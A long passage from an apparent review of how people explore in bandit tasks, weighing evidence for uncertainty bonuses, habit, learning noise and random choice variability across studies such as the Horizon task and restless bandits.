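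The researchers propose instead that people's prior expectations were too low for gains and too high for losses. Suppose a player who learns by a Kalman filter expects 40 points from each arm, with an SD of 20, and then sees an average of 60 from both. The estimate rises to 59.0 for the arm with three rewards but only to 57.2 for the arm with one, because one reward moves the estimate less far from the prior than three do. The less familiar arm therefore looks 1.7 points worse. If the player expects −40 and sees an average of −60, the estimates are −59.0 and −57.2, and the less familiar arm looks 1.7 points better.

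When the observed averages are 40 or −40, they match the prior, so neither arm has an advantage. The preference for the less familiar arm therefore falls as rewards get higher, as it did in the data. People would not need separate expectations for the two blocks to show this pattern, because a single expectation of rewards close to zero is too low for gains and too high for losses.

The logistic model has no term for a person's prior expectations, so the estimated bonus includes their effect. The sign of the bonus in one kind of game is therefore poor evidence of whether a person seeks or avoids information. Someone with low expectations could value information highly and still have a negative bonus.

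### What the difference between short and long games can show

Krueger and colleagues' result is a good reason to compare short and long games. A prior that favours one arm by 1.7 points does so whether one choice remains or six, so subtracting the short-game bonus from the long-game bonus removes the prior's effect. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the task, gives the same reason for using short games as a baseline, which is that they control for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity and how variable their choices are in general.

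The three players in the table differ in how much they like uncertain arms. All have a decision noise of 6 points. The percentages are how often each one chooses the less familiar arm when the two arms have equal averages.

| Player's fixed taste | Bonus, short games | Bonus, long games | Choice of less familiar arm, short games | Choice of less familiar arm, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes uncertain arms | 5 | 10 | 64% | 76% |
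| Indifferent | 0 | 5 | 50% | 64% |
| Dislikes uncertain arms | −5 | 0 | 36% | 50% |

The bonus differs by 5 points between short and long games for all three players, so by this measure they are equally strong directed explorers. Yet the last player never prefers the uncertain arm and only stops avoiding it in long games. The difference alone therefore doesn't show whether people sought uncertainty in long games or merely avoided it less. In the original experiment, the 8-point bonus in long games suggests that people sought it. Later, *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports avoidance in short games and a bonus close to zero in long ones, which suggests that people merely avoided uncertainty less.

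In Geana's second experiment, which used wheels of fortune, people also avoided the uncertain option when they had only one choice. Thirty people chose between two wheels with point values written on their slices. On one wheel, question marks covered four of the values. If the wheel stopped on a hidden value, that value stayed visible for the rest of the game. A game lasted either one spin or five. On the first spin, people chose the wheel with hidden values 38% of the time in one-spin games and 56% of the time in five-spin games. If neither wheel was better on average, people indifferent to the hidden values would have chosen each wheel 50% of the time, so about two thirds of the increase was a reduction in avoidance. Game length made no such difference in a control version without hidden values.

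A player who avoids uncertain arms less in long games may still value information. The player in the last row of the table may dislike uncertain arms by 5 points in every game and also value information at 5 points when there is time to use it. The two then cancel out in long games, and the difference between short and long games correctly measures the value placed on information. But the dislike itself may weaken in long games, perhaps because a bad result matters less when five more choices can make up for it. The difference would then have little to do with learning.

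An experimenter could test this by showing the rewards from both arms after every free choice. The player would learn the same amount whichever arm they chose, so curiosity about the less familiar arm would give them no reason to choose it. If they still chose it more often in long games, the cause would have to be something else, such as a weaker dislike of uncertainty.

The wheel experiments also give some reason to doubt that people adjust the bonus to how much they can learn. Geana varied how widely the numbers on a wheel were spread. The hidden numbers had the same spread as the visible ones, so participants had nothing to discover when the visible numbers were all equal and a lot to discover when they were widely spread. Yet in five-spin games, the fitted bonus for hidden values fell as the spread increased, and decision noise rose. Geana considers that participants may not have fully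 understood the instructions about the spread, which could explain the result. If they did understand them, people seem to respond to whether information will be useful at all, but not to how much of it there is.

Subtracting the noise in short games from the noise in long games removes any carelessness that is the same in both, but people may take less care over the first choice of a long game because they can correct a mistake with their next choice. Feng and colleagues found that people did make this first choice faster in long games, although in their reaction-time model most of the extra noise comes from reward having a weaker influence on the decision. It is well established that choices are noisier in long games, but this comparison alone does not show that people choose noisily in order to explore.

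Researchers who simply count choices of the less familiar arm can also mistake extra noise for directed exploration. If people avoid that arm in short games, more noise in long games will bring its share of choices closer to 50% even if the bonus stays the same. The error is probably small. With a constant bonus of −4 points, doubling the noise from 4 to 8 would increase the share by about one percentage point across the reward differences used in the task.

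## Experiments in which rewards keep changing

In the Horizon task, people explore for at most six choices, and each arm's average reward stays fixed. In a restless bandit, the averages keep changing for hundreds of trials, so a player who has found the best arm still has a reason to check the others. Results from restless bandits disagree, even though these conditions should make an uncertainty bonus easy to detect. Researchers have reported a bonus of practically zero, a clearly positive bonus and avoidance of uncertain arms, sometimes in nearly identical tasks.

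### Four drifting slot machines

The uncertainty bonus of practically zero comes from the best-known of these experiments, in which Daw and colleagues scanned 14 people's brains while they played four slot machines for points exchangeable for money. Each machine's average payoff drifted with an SD of 2.8 points per trial and tended back toward 50, and individual payoffs varied around that average with an SD of 4. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which was paying best, and at other times had chosen the one they thought was best.

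The researchers combined a Kalman filter with three choice rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. Softmax fitted much better than epsilon-greedy, so people's departures from the best-looking machine depended on how good the alternatives looked. Adding the bonus to softmax did not improve the fit. The best-fitting weight on uncertainty was so close to zero that the rule behaved like plain softmax, even when the researchers changed their assumptions about which parameters participants shared.

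Daw and colleagues then used the softmax model to sort the choices. They counted a choice of the machine with the highest estimate as exploitation (2,646 choices) and any other choice as exploration (1,515, or 36%). The frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, was more active during the exploratory choices. They took this as a sign that people explore by overriding a tendency to exploit, which would be hard to reconcile with bonus theories, because those combine information and reward into a single total. But they sorted the choices without considering uncertainty, so a player who stayed with a machine out of habit after another had overtaken it, or who pressed the wrong button, was also counted as exploring.

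Uncertainty can also influence choices without a bonus. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, found that a substantial number of participants seemed to weigh the probability that each arm was the best. Plain softmax outperformed softmax with a bonus in their experiment too.

This probability depends on both value and uncertainty. Suppose a player regularly chooses an arm with an estimate of 62, and last estimated another arm at 50. With the drift and noise of the four-armed task, the probability that the neglected arm is now better is about 3% two trials after the player last chose it, 10% after ten trials and 18% after thirty. A Thompson sampler chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, so it would become more likely to choose the neglected arm the longer it went without doing so. A plain softmax player with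 a temperature of 5 would choose that arm 8% of the time, however long it had been neglected.

With two arms, this probability never exceeds 50% for the worse-looking arm, whereas a large enough bonus would eventually make that arm the more likely choice. Daw and colleagues tested for a bonus, but none of their three rules used the probability of being best. Their result is therefore evidence against a bonus of a fixed number of points per unit of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that participants ignored uncertainty.

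### How habits distort the estimated bonus

None of the three rules accounted for habit either, and people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward. The arm they chose last is usually the one they are most certain about, because they have just seen a reward from it, while the other arms' rewards have drifted unseen. A habit of repeating choices can therefore look like a dislike of uncertainty or hide a real uncertainty bonus.

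Suppose a player has chosen arm A on every trial since last choosing arm B, and the two arms now have the same estimated value. With the drift and noise of the four-armed task, the SD of the belief about A stays at about 3.9 points while the SD for B grows. The table shows how often three players, all using softmax with a temperature of 5, would choose A again. The uncertainty bonus is one point per point of SD, and the repetition bias adds 10 points to the arm chosen last.

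| Trials since the last choice of B | SD for B | Bonus only | Repetition bias only | Bonus and repetition bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | 37% | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 28% | 88% | 74% |
| 30 | 12.4 | 15% | 88% | 57% |

If we fit these choices with a model that has a bonus but no repetition term, the model can explain a preference for A only by A's lower uncertainty, because the arms look equally good. It would estimate a negative bonus for the player with only a repetition bias, who doesn't care about uncertainty. It would also estimate one for the player with both, who likes uncertainty. In the second row, a weight a little below −1 would reproduce that player's 74%.

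Researchers can separate the two influences because the repetition bias is the same size on every trial, while the bonus grows as B becomes more uncertain. A player who actually disliked uncertainty, subtracting one point per point of SD, would repeat A more often the longer they had neglected B (63%, 72% and 85% in the three rows). Fitting a model with both terms can reveal this difference if people sometimes leave an arm alone for long enough.

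Win-stay, lose-shift can have the opposite effect. Suppose the player expects 60 points from A and 50 from B, and A then pays only 48. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.49, the usual value in this task for an arm chosen on every trial, lowers the estimate for A to about 54, so A still looks better. But a player who leaves any arm after a disappointing reward would switch to B. Since B has the lower estimate and the higher SD, a model without a term for this habit can fit the switch only as noise or an uncertainty bonus. Staying with an arm after a good reward can likewise look like uncertainty avoidance, so the overall error depends on how strongly people react to good and bad rewards.

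### What repetition terms do to the fitted bonus

Tuzsus and colleagues included repetition when they reanalysed the choices of the 31 men who had played the same task in the placebo condition of Chakroun and colleagues' L-dopa study. Of the 21 models they compared, the best for these men scored each arm as

score = mean of the belief + φ × SD of the belief + ρ × habit strength

and fed the scores into a softmax. The weight φ sets the uncertainty bonus, and ρ is the size of the repetition bias in points. Habit strength is a running average of past choices. After each trial, it moves part of the way toward 1 for the arm just chosen and toward 0 for the others. The typical man's habit strength moved 57% of the way, so choosing a new arm twice would raise its habit strength from 0 to 0.57 and then to 0.81. A single switch does not erase such a habit, which is why the model can capture repetition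 of choices made several trials ago.

The fitted bonus was reliably positive, with a median of 1.32 points per point of SD and individual values from −2.01 to 5.40. The median repetition bias was 9.66 points. With these medians and the SDs in the table, a neglected arm's bonus would outweigh a fully formed habit only after about 20 trials. As Tuzsus and colleagues also point out, Chakroun and colleagues had already shown that adding a simpler term for repeating the last choice raises the estimated bonus and improves the fit.

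The lack of a repetition term in their model is therefore a good explanation for why Daw and colleagues found no uncertainty bonus. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two studies tested different people and fitted their models differently. Refitting the original 14 participants' choices with a repetition term would test this explanation more directly.

Tuzsus and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on a large number of drifting bandits and gave 30 of them the same games as the men. The networks lost about as many points as people did by choosing inferior arms, but they switched arms on only 14.5% of trials, compared with 31.5% for people. Their median repetition bias was 16.6 points, and their median bonus was slightly negative (−0.23). The networks switched mostly when their internal estimate of future reward was low. This estimate closely followed the previous reward,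 so the pattern resembled lose-shift.

A player can therefore do as well as people in this task without seeking uncertainty, so it is hard to argue from people's good performance that they must use an uncertainty bonus. The networks lost some reward by staying too long with an arm that had become worse, while people lost some by sampling inferior arms. When the researchers simulated the fitted model, it switched arms more often than both the people and the networks, so it doesn't fully capture their tendency to stay with an arm.

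### Curiosity about change and caution about the unknown

Repetition does not seem to explain all the avoidance researchers have found. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) reanalysed choices from their six-armed task. Their earlier analysis had found that people avoided arms with high estimation uncertainty, and this remained true when the models allowed for repetition, which they call "sticky choice". They proposed that people want both to learn about unknown options, which may be rewarding, and to avoid them, because they may be dangerous.

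The task made it possible to distinguish uncertainty about an arm's value from the suspicion that the value had just changed. Three blue arms each paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss franc, and three red arms each paid 2, 0 or −2. On each trial, there was a 1/16 chance that the average payoffs of all three blue arms would change sign, so that losing arms became profitable and vice versa. For the red arms, the chance was 1/4. Participants knew that changes would come without warning and that the red arms were less stable, but not how often either colour changed.

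The researchers' combined model scores each arm by its expected payoff minus a penalty for estimation uncertainty. It then lowers the score of the arm just chosen by the probability that a change has just occurred, and raises the scores of the other arms of the same colour by the same amount. Suppose a red arm that has been winning suddenly loses 2 francs, and the player thinks there is a 70% chance that the red arms have changed. That arm's score falls by 0.7, and the scores of the other two red arms rise by 0.7. Of those two, the one the player knows better has the higher score, all else equal.

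For 95% of the 62 participants, a model with only a response to change fitted better than one with only avoidance of estimation uncertainty. Adding avoidance to the first model improved the fit for 82%. In 500 simulated games of this task, each with 500 trials, players who combined the two earned the most. Players who only avoided uncertainty earned less, but still more than those who sought or ignored it.

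The evidence for curiosity is less convincing than the model comparison suggests. In the model, a change seems most likely after a surprising result, so the player is predicted to move away from the arm that produced it. Someone who leaves an arm after an unexpected loss, a habit called lose-shift, would behave in much the same way. None of the compared models had a separate term for lose-shift, so it could explain the improved fit. The researchers also gave value and both kinds of uncertainty equal weight instead of estimating the weights for each person, although they report similar results with other weightings. The fits therefore reveal little about how strongly people felt either motive.

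Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that caution was strong here because participants could lose substantial sums, and weak in some other tasks because exploring cost little. This is plausible, but Krueger and colleagues found that people chose the less familiar arm more often with losses than with gains, so the possibility of losing can't be enough on its own to make people avoid uncertainty. Another suggestion is that people have less reason to learn when everything keeps changing, because what they learn is soon outdated. For drifting arms, though, Piray proved that higher volatility never lowers the uncertainty bonus a player should give, so people who lose interest in learning for this reason would be making a mistake.

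### When people believe that stable rewards change

The estimated bonus also depends on what people believe about the arms. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, argue that people often expect rewards to change even when they don't, and that a model that leaves this out will underestimate the bonus. Zhang and Yu found that choices in the Amsterdam games were best described by a forgetful learner, a model in which people expect rewards to change.

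Guo and Yu reanalysed an experiment by Irene Cogliati Dezza and colleagues in which 21 people each played 128 games with three arms. The participants knew that each arm's average reward stayed the same throughout a game. Each game began with six forced choices. In half the games, participants saw four rewards from one arm, two from another and none from the third. In the other half, they saw two from each. They then made between one and six free choices, without knowing in advance how many they would have.

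The researchers compared a delta rule, a Kalman filter for stable arms, and a model in which all the averages drift toward a common level. Adding an uncertainty bonus improved the fit of all three, but the drift model fitted best overall. It described all but one participant better than the delta rule with a bonus did. Its bonus was also much larger, at 4.05 points per point of SD. According to this model, uncertainty drove more than half of the first free choices in the games with unequal information. Only two of the 21 participants had a negative bonus.

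The fitted level toward which the averages drift explains why the bonus is so large. It was about −82 points, although every reward in the task was between 1 and 100. On each trial, the estimate for an unchosen arm moves 6% of the way to that level. With these average values, an estimate that starts at 40 points would fall to about 2 after the six forced choices if the player never saw a reward from that arm. Yet most participants chose the unseen arm on roughly two thirds of their first free choices in these games. To reproduce this, the model must include a bonus large enough to offset the low estimate. The SD of an arm's next average was typically between 10 and 20 points, so a weight of 4.05 adds 40 to 80 points.

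It is therefore misleading to compare this bonus directly with one from a model in which unseen arms keep their value. A model with a very low expected reward for an unfamiliar arm and a large bonus can predict that people choose it, and so can a model with an average expected reward and a small bonus. The same problem with prior expectations arose in Krueger and colleagues' data from the Horizon task.

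The later choices give Guo and Yu's explanation some support. People often tried the unseen arm once, got a poor reward and returned to a familiar arm. In the model that assumes drift, one reward removes much of the uncertainty about an arm, so the bonus falls quickly and the player switches back. The delta rule's bonus falls by the same amount with each observation, which makes the quick return harder to explain. But the Kalman filter for stable arms also reduces uncertainty most after the first reward, and the average probability it gave to people's first free choices was only about 0.01 lower than that of the model that assumes drift. The evidence that people believe in change is therefore stronger than the evidence for a bonus of any particular size.

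In Guo and Yu's parameter recovery test, the true and recovered values had a correlation of 0.90 for the bonus and 0.92 for the level toward which the averages drift. The data can therefore separate the two parameters if people learn as the model assumes. But the test doesn't show that people expect rewards to sink far below zero. A low fitted level could also reflect a reluctance to return to arms they haven't chosen for a while, which would be another form of habit.

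### Sudden changes with forced choices

A more recent experiment addressed several of these problems. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, by Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, analysed the choices of 56 people who played a two-armed bandit in a laboratory session and again in a brain scanner, on average ten days later. Each arm's average reward was 30, 50 or 70 points and jumped to another of these levels about once every 24 trials, independently of the other arm. Individual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 10 in one half of each block and 20 in the other, and a symbol on the screen showed which applied. The standard deviation was always the same for both arms, so a preference for variable rewards could not make people favour one of them.

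After every eight free choices, participants made four forced choices, in which the computer dictated the arm. This reduced the usual negative correlation between value and uncertainty, though the correlation built up again during each run of free choices. From time to time, participants also guessed each arm's current level and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They knew the three levels and how often the averages changed.

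The researchers modelled learning with an ideal observer that keeps a probability for each of the three levels. They defined uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely level. Suppose the player starts out considering the three levels equally likely for an arm, and the arm gives a reward of 62. If the scatter has an SD of 10, the probabilities become about 0.60 for the level of 70, 0.40 for 50 and almost zero for 30, so uncertainty is 0.40. If the SD is 20, the same reward leaves an uncertainty of about 0.55. Uncertainty then grows while the player leaves the arm alone, because its level may have jumped.

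People's guesses matched the observer's most likely level 61% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Their confidence also correlated with the observer's certainty, by 0.30 on average, and the correlation was statistically reliable for 43 of the 56 people. As in Fan and colleagues' task, people tracked uncertainty, but less accurately than value.

They also behaved as if the arms changed much more often than they did. The fitted probability of a change was 0.16 per trial, or about once every six trials, when the true probability was 0.042. Participants knew the true rate, so missing information can't be the cause. They may have forgotten older rewards, which would look like a belief in frequent change. However, their confidence ratings suggest that the high fitted rate isn't just an artifact of the choice model, because the ratings correlated more strongly with an observer that used each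 person's fitted rate than with one that used the true rate (0.30 versus 0.26 on average). This supports Guo and Yu's claim that people overestimate change, in a task where the arms really did change.

Paunov and colleagues modelled whether a person would repeat the last choice or switch. The model included the difference in expected reward between the arms, the difference in their uncertainty, total uncertainty, a general tendency to repeat, and two terms for the surprise in the last reward, which captured win-stay, lose-shift. With all these factors included, the model assigned an average probability of 71.8% to people's actual choices. The researchers then removed each factor in turn and measured how much this average fell.

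| Factor removed | Fall in predicted probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difference in expected reward | 7.28 |
| Tendency to repeat | 5.72 |
| Surprise in the last reward | 0.47 |
| Size of the surprise, whether good or bad | 0.19 |
| Difference in uncertainty | 0.11 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 |

By this measure, repetition matters about 50 times as much as the difference in uncertainty, and value more than 60 times as much. The uncertainty terms still improved predictions reliably, so the effect is real but very small. The comparison slightly understates each factor's importance, because the remaining factors can partly stand in for the one removed.

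On average, people slightly avoided the more uncertain arm (a weight of −0.073, p = 0.01). If a typical person would otherwise repeat a choice 75% of the time, an increase of one SD in the relative uncertainty of the arm they last chose would lower that to about 74%. But individual weights ranged from clear avoidance to clear seeking, and they were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two sessions. Random errors in the fits would not produce that correlation, so at least some of the spread reflects real differences between people. The correlation between sessions was 0.66 for the tendency to repeat and only 0.20, which could be due to chance, for the effect of total uncertainty.

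People with higher scores for current anxiety avoided uncertainty more (a correlation of −0.32). This agrees with Fan and colleagues' result for physical anxiety and extends it to arms that have the same observation noise and change equally often. The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because participants completed eight questionnaires and some of the many possible correlations would be this strong by chance.

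These habits also varied with uncertainty. People reacted more strongly to the surprise in the last reward when they were more unsure about both arms, or about the arm they had not just chosen. They were also slightly more likely to repeat their choice when total uncertainty was high. Paunov and colleagues interpret this as people falling back on simple habits when they have little evidence about value. Total uncertainty might also make choices depend less on value, as in Thompson sampling, but adding a term for this effect did not improve the predictions. In Fan and colleagues' work with stable and fluctuating arms, by contrast, value divided by total uncertainty did help to predict choices.

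The repetition term is also hard to interpret, because it captures every repeated choice that the rest of the model fails to explain. If a participant kept choosing an arm because they thought it was better than the ideal observer's estimate, the model would count this as habit. The reaction to surprise could similarly come from giving recent rewards too much weight in learning. Paunov and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The large contribution of repetition therefore shows that people stay with an arm more than the observer's values imply, but it doesn't explain why they do.

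### Explaining the different results

Paunov and colleagues suggest that mixed results could arise because people differ and many samples are small. In their data, the weights on uncertainty averaged −0.073, with an SD of about 0.21. If the weights were normally distributed, about a third of people would have a positive weight, and the average would be positive in about one in ten random groups of 14 and one in forty groups of 31. Few of those groups of 31 would have an average clearly above zero. Differences between people can therefore explain some disagreement among small studies, but probably not the reliably positive bonus in Tuzsus and colleagues' 31 men.

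Repetition can't explain that difference either, because both models allowed for it, yet one analysis gave a positive uncertainty bonus and the other slight avoidance. Paunov and colleagues did find that leaving out repetition and the reaction to surprise significantly changed the estimated preference for uncertainty.

Part of the gap may come from how the model estimates each arm's value. In the four-armed task, a neglected arm becomes more uncertain, and its average reward tends to move back toward 50. Tuzsus and colleagues assumed that people know exactly how fast this happens. Under that assumption, an arm last estimated at 30 would be at about 36 after 20 trials. A player who expected it to have recovered fully to 50 would choose it more often than the model predicts. Within the model, only an uncertainty bonus could account for those extra choices, because the arm has also become more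 uncertain. A player who expected no recovery would choose the arm less often than predicted and would seem to avoid uncertainty. Forced choices make this error less serious because they show people recent rewards from poor arms as well as good ones, so the near-zero average found by Paunov and colleagues is the better-controlled estimate of how people respond to uncertainty itself.

This result may not apply to other tasks. Paunov and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of score, which gave participants less reason to work at learning about the arms. With only two arms, the four forced choices in every twelve trials also gave participants information they would otherwise have had to look for. Someone who expects to be shown the neglected arm soon has less need to choose it. The design that best separates value from uncertainty may therefore also reduce people's motive to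 explore.

People may also change how they explore from one task to another. Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023) concluded this in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, after giving the same 30 people a bandit task with changing rewards and one with stable rewards. If they are right, a person can have a positive bonus in one task and a negative one in another, like those in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, without either estimate being wrong. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks, researchers would need to give the same people arms whose rewards drift and arms whose rewards jump, with and without forced choices, and fit every version using models with the same terms for habit.

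## Where the variability in choices comes from

Every model discussed so far has a parameter for decision noise, which accounts for the choices the rest of the model fails to predict. Some of that noise may be true randomness in the brain. But people may also follow rules that the researcher left out of the model, learn imprecisely, or press a key without paying attention. All of these raise the fitted noise, but only some are related to exploration.

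Wang and Wilson illustrate an omitted rule with a diner who usually prefers one restaurant but avoids it whenever an ex-partner is inside. The diner's choices look random to anyone who doesn't know about the ex, even though they entirely follow a rule.

The same can happen in the Horizon task. Suppose a player adds 8 points to the average reward of the arm the computer made them play last, then always picks the arm with the higher adjusted average. A researcher who doesn't know this fits a softmax to the difference in average reward. In the table, the better-looking arm leads by 4 points in half of the games and by 12 in the rest, and it was the last forced choice half of the time.

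| Lead of the better-looking arm | Player picks it if it was the last forced choice | Player picks it if it was not | Overall | Best-fitting softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 12 points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The fitted softmax has a temperature of 4.6 points, although the player's true noise is zero. Adding a term for the last forced choice would reduce the fitted noise to zero. If the player added more than 12 points in long games, they would pick the better-looking arm only half the time at either lead, and the researcher would conclude that the player was exploring at random.

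Lapses of attention produce a different pattern of choices. Someone who sometimes presses a random key behaves like an epsilon-greedy player and occasionally picks even an arm that looks far worse. The logistic model of the Horizon task has no separate term for lapses, so its decision noise term also includes their effects.

### Playing the same game twice

If a player's rule depends only on the rewards in the current game, the player should make the same choice when the same rewards appear again. To test this, Wang and Wilson showed people the forced choices and rewards of each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. They recruited 80 students and excluded 15 who did not perform reliably above chance. There were 65 repeated pairs per person on average. The player in the table would have chosen the same arm in both games of every pair.

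If the noise in people's choices is new each time, they will sometimes choose differently when they play the same game twice. Someone who picks the worse-looking arm with probability p will do so in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is 32% when p is 20%. Wang and Wilson calculated this separately for each reward difference and information condition, because averaging p over easy and hard games first would overestimate the disagreement. For example, if p is zero in half of the games and 40% in the others, the expected disagreement is 24%, but using the average p of 20% would give 32%.

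People contradicted themselves less often than they would have if the noise in their choices were purely random. This held in short and long games, and whether or not the two arms were equally familiar. But they were still far from consistent, and they contradicted themselves more often in long games. So at least part of the extra variability in long games does not come from a fixed response to the rewards.

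The researchers split decision noise into a part that stays the same when a game is repeated and a part that is new each time. The repeatable part accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. In simulations, their method recovered the new part almost exactly but underestimated the standard deviation of the repeatable part by about a third. A crude correction for this would raise the repeatable part's share of the variance to about 26%.

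Wang and Wilson call the remaining variance, up to 86%, random, but describe it as an upper limit on true randomness. It includes the effects of anything that differed between the two occasions, such as where people were looking. It also includes variability from rules that depend on earlier games. Someone who always changes sides after a bad game follows a strict rule, but would often choose differently when the same game was repeated.

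### Errors in learning

People may also pick the worse-looking arm because they have misjudged what it pays. In the models described so far, learning is exact and noise enters only at the moment of choice. A model with learning noise adds a random error to each update of the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate) + error

The error in each update averages zero, and its SD is a constant, ζ, times the size of the prediction error. Surprising rewards therefore lead to less precise updates. A softmax then turns the estimates into choices, so the model has noise in both the updates and the choices.

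Suppose a player's estimate is 56 for arm A and 50 for arm B, and A then pays 46. With α at 0.3, an exact learner would lower the estimate for A to 53 and stay with A. If ζ is 0.5, the error in the update has an SD of 5 points, and the player's estimate for A falls below 50 about 27% of the time. The player then picks B because it looks better to them. A researcher whose model puts A ahead would count that choice as exploration.

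Learning noise and choice noise produce different patterns over several trials. A softmax player's choice noise is independent from one trial to the next, so a careless choice has no direct effect on later ones. Learning noise causes errors in the player's value estimates. These errors persist until new rewards correct them, and the player may learn nothing more about one option while choosing the other. Learning noise therefore tends to produce runs of apparently wrong choices.

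Researchers fitted a model of this kind to the choices of 59 people in two experiments with changing rewards. Learning noise accounted for more than half of the choices that failed to maximize expected value, and softmax noise for the rest. When participants saw only the reward from the arm they had chosen, the best model needed both kinds of noise. When they also saw the reward the other arm would have given, it needed only learning noise. In that condition, the data were about 10¹⁶ times more probable under a model that always picked the arm with the highest noisy estimate than under one that added a softmax.

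People who see both rewards have no reason to explore, so the softmax noise in the first condition may well reflect exploration. If so, a model without learning noise overstates how much people explore at random. But people who don't see the other arm's rewards also have to guess how that arm has changed, and their guesses may differ from the model's. The softmax noise could reflect these differences.

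The fitted learning errors varied with pupil dilation and with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The errors therefore seem to reflect something that happens in people, not just flaws in the model. The measurements don't show that the errors are random, though, because the errors could follow a pattern that the delta rule leaves out.

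Similar evidence comes from outside bandit tasks. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people combined several uncertain cues to work out which answer was correct. Noise in the reasoning itself explained almost all of the departures from ideal performance. This noise would enter after every cue and accumulate, whereas noise in perceiving the cues would affect the evidence for all the answers together, and noise in responding would enter once, at the end.

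Learning noise and choice noise can also change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) reports that when rewards were more volatile, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in two other conditions. A single parameter for decision noise would combine the two changes and could hide both.

Wang and Wilson suggest that errors in working out the best choice could also explain the extra noise in long games, where the best choice is harder to calculate. This is plausible when one arm is less familiar than the other, but less so in equal-information games, where the arm with the higher average is always the best first choice.

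### What reaction times add

Choices alone don't show how people become noisier in long games, but reaction times give some indication. Feng and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to both choices and reaction times. In this model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one arm over the other. The total moves up or down in small random steps, but on average it drifts toward the arm with the advantage. The drift rate is the speed of that average movement, and the threshold is the distance the total must travel in either direction before the person responds.

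If the total starts midway between the thresholds and we fix the size of the random steps at 1,

probability of the better-looking arm = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × drift rate × threshold))

This probability depends only on the product of the drift rate and the threshold, so halving either one has the same effect on choices. The effects on speed are very different, as the table shows. The times leave out how long it takes to see the screen and press a key.

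| Drift rate | Threshold | Chooses the better-looking arm | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |

A lower threshold makes a person's choices noisier because they decide too hastily, while a lower drift rate does so because the difference in reward influences them less, and it also makes them slower to decide. Feng and colleagues found signs of both. When the arms looked equally good, people decided faster in long games than in short ones, at least if one arm was less familiar. But a large difference in reward sped them up less in long games, so for most reward differences they were slower than in short games.

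In the fitted model, reward affected the drift rate about 65% as strongly in long games as in short ones, while the threshold was about 93% as high. Most of the extra noise in long games therefore comes from the weaker effect of reward. Together, the two changes would make choices about 1.7 times as noisy, but noise more than doubled in the logistic model. The starting point leaned less toward the better-looking arm in long games, which may explain part of the difference.

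Feng and colleagues describe this as a fall in the signal-to-noise ratio because they could not tell whether the signal had weakened or the noise had grown. If the drift rate, the threshold and the random step size all doubled, every choice and reaction time would stay the same. Researchers therefore fix the step size, so a lower fitted drift rate can mean either that reward counts for less or that the evidence is noisier.

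Wang and Wilson argue that people give reward less weight in long games. Decision noise is measured in points of reward, so halving the weight on reward would make both the repeatable and the new part of the noise appear to double. When games were repeated, both parts grew by about the same proportion in long games, whereas extra randomness alone would have increased only the new part. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the repeatable part, which their method estimates less accurately.

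If people give reward less weight, the fitted uncertainty bonus should also grow, because it too is measured in points. The larger bonus in long games could be a by-product of the same change. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues found that the less familiar arm also had a stronger effect on the drift rate in long games, separately from the effect of reward.

### Looking for hidden rules with neural networks

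Another way to find omitted rules is to fit a model that can learn almost any regular relationship between what people have seen and what they choose. Luo and colleagues did this with neural networks. If the extra variability in long games came from rules that the logistic model leaves out, the networks should have learned them, and long games should have become nearly as predictable as short ones.

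The researchers pooled Horizon task data from several earlier studies, covering 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 and about 169,000 games. They trained neural networks of seven designs to predict the first free choice from the four forced choices and their rewards, the length of the game and whether the arms were equally familiar. One design took in all four forced trials at once, four were recurrent networks that processed the trials in order, and two used attention, the mechanism behind current language models. The researchers used 80% of the games for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 10% for the final test.

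All seven networks fitted better than the logistic model. The researchers measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that uses only how often people choose the right-hand arm and 1 for perfect prediction. The logistic model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. This means the logistic model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 0.58 and the networks gave them between 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

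Much of this improvement seems to come from the players' identities, which the networks in that comparison also received as input. Without this information, the networks were no more accurate than a single logistic model fitted to all players, as the first two rows of the next table show. The percentages for the networks are averages across designs.

| Data and model | Correct predictions, short games | Correct predictions, long games |
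|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, logistic model | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Everyone together, networks | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Separate logistic model for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game only, logistic model | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| First game only, networks | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Recurrent networks with information from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

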